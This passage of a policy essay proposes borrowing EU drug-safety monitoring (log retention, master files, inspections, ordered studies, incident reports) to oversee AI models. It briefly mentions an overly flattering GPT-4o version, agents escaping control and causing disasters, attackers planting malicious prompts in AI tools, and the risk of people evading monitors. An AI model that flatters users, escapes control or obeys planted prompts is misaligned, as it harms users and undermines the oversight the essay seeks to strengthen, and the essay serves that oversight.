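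The arrangement depends on one company remaining responsible even when it hires others to do the work, and on those contractors cooperating. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), most of which has applied since February 2026, requires contractors that do safety work to accept inspection, and authorities may inspect them even if their contracts don't provide for it. An AI law would need a similar rule for hosts and suppliers of monitoring software, because otherwise a private contract could prevent inspectors from seeing the logs. Where different companies develop, host and sell a system, each would need its own file describing what it and the others hold.

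An AI master file would list every kind of log and how long the company keeps it. It would also describe what the automatic monitors look for, who can change them or switch them off, and how staff decide whether a complaint is an incident. OpenAI invited METR back after the first two days of its visit partly to clear up questions about the data, and a file like this might have answered some of them in advance. The file would describe records rather than reproduce them, so it would contain almost no private conversations. But it would have to stay confidential, because details of the monitors would help people evade them.

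A company's staff may not follow the system described in its file. To check, an inspector could choose 20 complaints and trace each from its arrival to the company's decision. EU drug companies must keep records that make this possible, including the date of each decision and how the company reached it. Such records would have been useful in the Oraflex case, where the main question was when Eli Lilly learned of particular deaths.

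The qualified person is usually on the company's payroll, so they may find it hard to oppose their managers. New York's AI law already requires large developers to name a contact for officials, but that contact may have no power inside the company. A rule closer to the drug rule would let the contact order staff to preserve logs. Lawmakers could go further than drug law and protect the contact from dismissal for doing so. A role like this costs little and ensures that a regulator always knows whom to call, though it is hard to measure how much harm it prevents.

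### Studies that a regulator can order

Case reports cannot answer some questions, however many arrive. For example, reports of depression among teenagers who use companion chatbots cannot show whether the chatbots caused it, because many of those teenagers would have been depressed anyway. To answer such questions about drugs, European authorities can order the company to run and pay for a study of patients in ordinary care. The company submits a draft plan for the authorities to review. It must now also enter the plan in a register kept by the European Medicines Agency before it starts collecting data, and add a summary of the results within a month of finishing the final report. Registering the plan makes it harder for the company to change the study question if the results look bad.

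An order to conduct research works only if the company fears the consequences of ignoring it, as the FDA's experience before 2007 showed. The EU's fines could make such an order to an AI developer credible, but the American state laws give officials no power to issue one.

A major advantage of AI is that experiments can run much faster than drug trials. Suppose an overseer suspects that a new version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses in 20 of every million sessions, compared with 10 for the old version. A randomised trial would need about 2.4 million sessions on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A drug company could not enrol that many patients, but a chatbot with 10 million sessions a day could reach the combined 4.8 million in about half a day.

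Somebody would then have to find the bad answers. If an automatic classifier wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, it would produce five to ten false alarms for every real case. People would need to review about 540 flagged sessions, which a small team could manage. Linking the advice to injuries would take much longer and require more than the logs.

Harms that develop slowly still need long studies. Williams and Scurrell point out that emotional dependence can build up over months of conversation, so tests of single answers cannot detect it. Researchers would have to recruit volunteers and follow them, and the developer would probably change the model before they finished. An overseer could therefore order a study of the whole service that records which version each volunteer used. Even in medicine, where follow-up is most established, few developers plan for it. Williams and Scurrell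 cite a finding that only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI tools have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Case reports, queries and redacted reports

An AI counterpart to a valid drug report would need to identify a reporter, an affected person or organisation, a suspected harm and the exact version of the model. Because biological medicines vary slightly between batches, EU law already requires authorities to try to identify the batch number as well as the name. An AI report would similarly need to record the system prompt and the tools the model could use.

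The duty to report should begin with a reasonable suspicion, as it does for drugs, rather than the findings about causes or catastrophic risk that the American state laws sometimes require. This lower threshold would bring in far more reports, so developers could report each death, serious injury and escape by an agent individually and give monthly totals for milder harms. The monitoring scheme that Williams and Scurrell propose also escalates cases by severity rather than number. The totals would still matter because severity alone would miss a small harm to millions of people.

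Most chatbot users don't have a doctor watching over them. A law can partly make up for this by requiring developers to provide an easy way to complain and to keep every complaint that alleges harm. The overseer could then read a sample of the complaints that the company decided not to report.

Distributed queries would transfer less well at first, because AI developers would be answering questions about their own products. An overseer could try them with large business customers, or with developers whose logging it had already inspected. *Beyond Training* found no monitoring or enforcement tool adequate against a company backed by a capable state. A developer without such backing would be easier to check, but anyone relying on its answers would still need other evidence.

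Europe's disclosure rule would suit AI developers' periodic reports, results of ordered studies and reports on closed incidents very well. These documents are limited in length and written for outsiders, so developers could justify their redactions one passage at a time, as drug companies do. The rule should not cover conversations. The law would also need a temporary exception for unfixed security flaws.

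Companies would win some of these arguments. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a fairly specific harm. The European approach might have allowed some of those redactions, but Anthropic could not have made the final decision.

### Leverage without an approval stage

Most jurisdictions let developers release a model without permission, so regulators there cannot make safety duties a condition of sale. This seems to be the most serious difference from drugs. But the FDA's power to withdraw approval did little to get late studies finished, so a regulator needs smaller penalties that it can use in practice.

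Access to a large market is the closest substitute. The EU can already bar a general-purpose model from its market. Its maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, or 150 times the maximum in the 2007 American drug law. Smaller countries have less leverage because a developer might leave.

Governments also buy AI, and a procurement contract could require the supplier to keep logs, name a responsible person and report usage. The contract should cover the supplier's public products too, or officials will learn only about the version they bought. Procurement gives governments no leverage over a developer that doesn't want their business, and a department that urgently needs a model may be reluctant to insist on these terms.

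Governments can also offer legal protection. A law could prevent plaintiffs from using a prompt and honest incident report as evidence against the developer, while still letting them sue on other evidence. This is narrower than the protection from penalties that Gailmard and colleagues propose and less likely to shield a careless company, but it would appeal only to developers that expect to be sued.

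In the United States, conditions attached to contracts or legal protection are probably also easier to defend in court than conditions on ordinary sales, because a company can decline the contract or the protection and still sell its product. The Supreme Court's ruling on raisins put conditions on ordinary sales in doubt.

The overseer also needs money for staff. EU law allows drug regulators to charge companies fees for monitoring, provided the regulators keep permanent control of the money and remain independent. AI developers could pay similar fees, which would make the overseer less dependent on a legislature's annual budget.

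### Changing models, uncertain causes, hostile users and private speech

By the time an overseer has studied one version of a model, most people may be using another. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of GPT-4o after about a week, whereas Servier sold benfluorex for 33 years. The format of periodic drug reports could partly address this problem. One report normally covers an active substance in all its forms, with separate exposure figures for each. An AI report could likewise cover a family of models, with a row for every version, including those already withdrawn. Even a short-lived version can be used heavily, so there may be enough data to judge it. The developer would have to keep a working copy in case investigators needed to test it.

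Causes are hard to assign because a harm may involve the model, another company's application, a faulty web page and the user's own decisions. Drug regulators also work with uncertain causes, but AI is easier to test in one respect, because a developer that has kept the old version can run the same conversation 1,000 times on each version. If the model recommends a dangerous dose in 300 runs on the new version and 2 on the old one, the update very probably caused the increase. This would not prove that the advice killed a particular patient. Comparing rates of such harm between groups will usually reveal more than arguing over single cases.

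Some users of AI models try to cause harm. Drug monitoring covers abuse, overdose and use outside the approved purpose, and companies describe such patterns in their periodic reports. But a person who misuses a medicine usually harms themselves, while someone who misuses a model may attack others and change methods after reading how the last attempt failed. Williams and Scurrell cite a security company's report that attackers planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. An overseer could publish the number of attacks and keep the methods confidential. It should also count misuse separately from accidents, since a fall in one could hide a rise in the other. Hostile users might file false reports, so officials would need to check some reports against the logs.

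The content of the logs is probably the hardest problem. A chatbot conversation may reveal why someone takes an antidepressant, while an insurance record may show only that they take it. Under EU drug rules, companies may process identifiable data only where necessary and may replace names with pseudonyms. Pseudonyms protect people less well in conversations, because users describe their jobs, families and home towns, and a reader may recognise them from those details. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring how a company trains a model.

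An overseer should therefore have less access to AI conversations than drug regulators have to case files. It could routinely receive totals and descriptions of incidents, and read a conversation only to investigate a stated harm. The overseer would miss some problems that a search of all conversations would find, but that seems acceptable because officials could easily abuse such a search.

None of these measures helps much with models whose weights anyone can download. Cloud hosts could report their usage totals, and download figures could serve as a last resort for estimating use, like tonnes of a drug sold. Download figures would be a very rough guide, because one download may supply a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

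### What other proposals borrow

Most proposals that draw on drug safety start with case reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a system for reporting adverse events a "critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. Gailmard and colleagues want developers and users to report to government, while Dai and colleagues focus on people affected by a particular system. Both proposals would produce information that nobody collects systematically now, but on their own they would measure common harms as poorly as early drug monitoring did.

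Abraham and colleagues suggest tying legal duties to their six phases, so that scrutiny would increase when a type of incident started to spread. They accept that accurate monitoring depends on better exposure reporting. Until that exists, a legal trigger would be risky, because their own phases for self-driving cars differed greatly between news-based and official data. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using reports to improve the tests that developers run before release. When an FDA database showed that some medical devices failed more often for certain racial groups, the findings helped shape guidance on whom companies should include in trials.

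The comparison with drugs can also mislead regulators, who may expect a model to have one purpose and a list of side effects. Weidinger and colleagues value the comparison, but they stress that developers design generative AI for open-ended use and that people can form long relationships with it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that safety standards start from a product's intended use, and that frontier AI companies must look well beyond it. This is a good reason to report harms by type of task and to avoid a single verdict on whether a model is safe.

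Another objection is that harm rates give little warning of catastrophes. Drug harms happen to one patient after another, so regulators can spot a problem from the rate before many more people suffer. A rate is little help if the main danger is one enormous event, such as an agent that causes a disaster after escaping control. A developer could have a billion harmless sessions and still be unprepared for it. For this kind of risk, aviation's investigations of near misses are a better model than drug statistics. Pharmacovigilance suits harms spread across many users, and those harms are already common enough to justify copying parts of it alongside these investigations.

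### The order of adoption

Log retention should come first, because no later law can recover a log that a company has deleted. EU drug companies keep safety data and documents for as long as a drug is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. An AI rule could require developers to keep complaints, incident files, decisions and usage totals for years, and ordinary conversations for a much shorter fixed period. If there were a complaint or a suspected incident, developers would have to keep the conversations it concerned. They should probably also keep some basic technical records, such as the model version and the time of each session, for at least a year, because people can be slow to report harm.

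Common definitions should also come early. Regulators and drug companies began negotiating shared standards in 1990, but Wiktorowicz and colleagues found in 2018 that the rules for reporting reactions still differed. The United States required reports whether or not anyone suspected the drug was the cause, while the EU, Canada and Japan required them only when someone did. If AI developers spend ten years counting sessions and incidents in their own ways, nobody will be able to compare the early figures with later ones. Sidhu and colleagues offer a reporting template as a starting point for common rules. Companies will need to help write the definitions because they know how their systems work, but regulators should have the final vote. Industry representatives chaired some committees in the international body for drug standards until reforms in 2012.

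The first law should also avoid promising that everything companies submit will stay secret, because the pesticide case suggests that American courts will hold the government to such a promise. The law can protect trade secrets and private information while letting officials publish the rest, now or later. California, New York and Illinois could narrow their public-records exemptions for future incident reports before developers come to rely on them.

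The same law should give the overseer the power to inspect records and order studies, even if the overseer is too small to use it much at first. Congress took a long time to grant the power to order drug studies, which is a reason not to leave such a power for later. The master file and periodic usage reports could follow within a year or so, since large developers already have most of the information.

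The details can be settled later if a regulator can change them without a new law. The European Commission made such a change for drugs in 2025. Companies had been recording every departure from their safety procedures in the master file, and the Commission limited this to major or critical departures because recording the rest created unnecessary paperwork. The list of minor AI harms, the layout of reports and the retention period for each kind of record will probably need similar corrections.

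Lawmakers should be careful with long transition periods. The EU published a broader reform of its drug laws on 3 December 2026, and *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European research network for children's medicines, reports that most of it will apply only from December 2028. Two years is manageable for drugs that stay on sale for decades, but an AI developer could release and retire several models in that time, so a duty to keep records should start within months.

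Distributed queries and access for outside researchers can come last. Both need reliable logs in a common format, and an overseer will have to inspect a few developers before it knows whether it can trust their answers.
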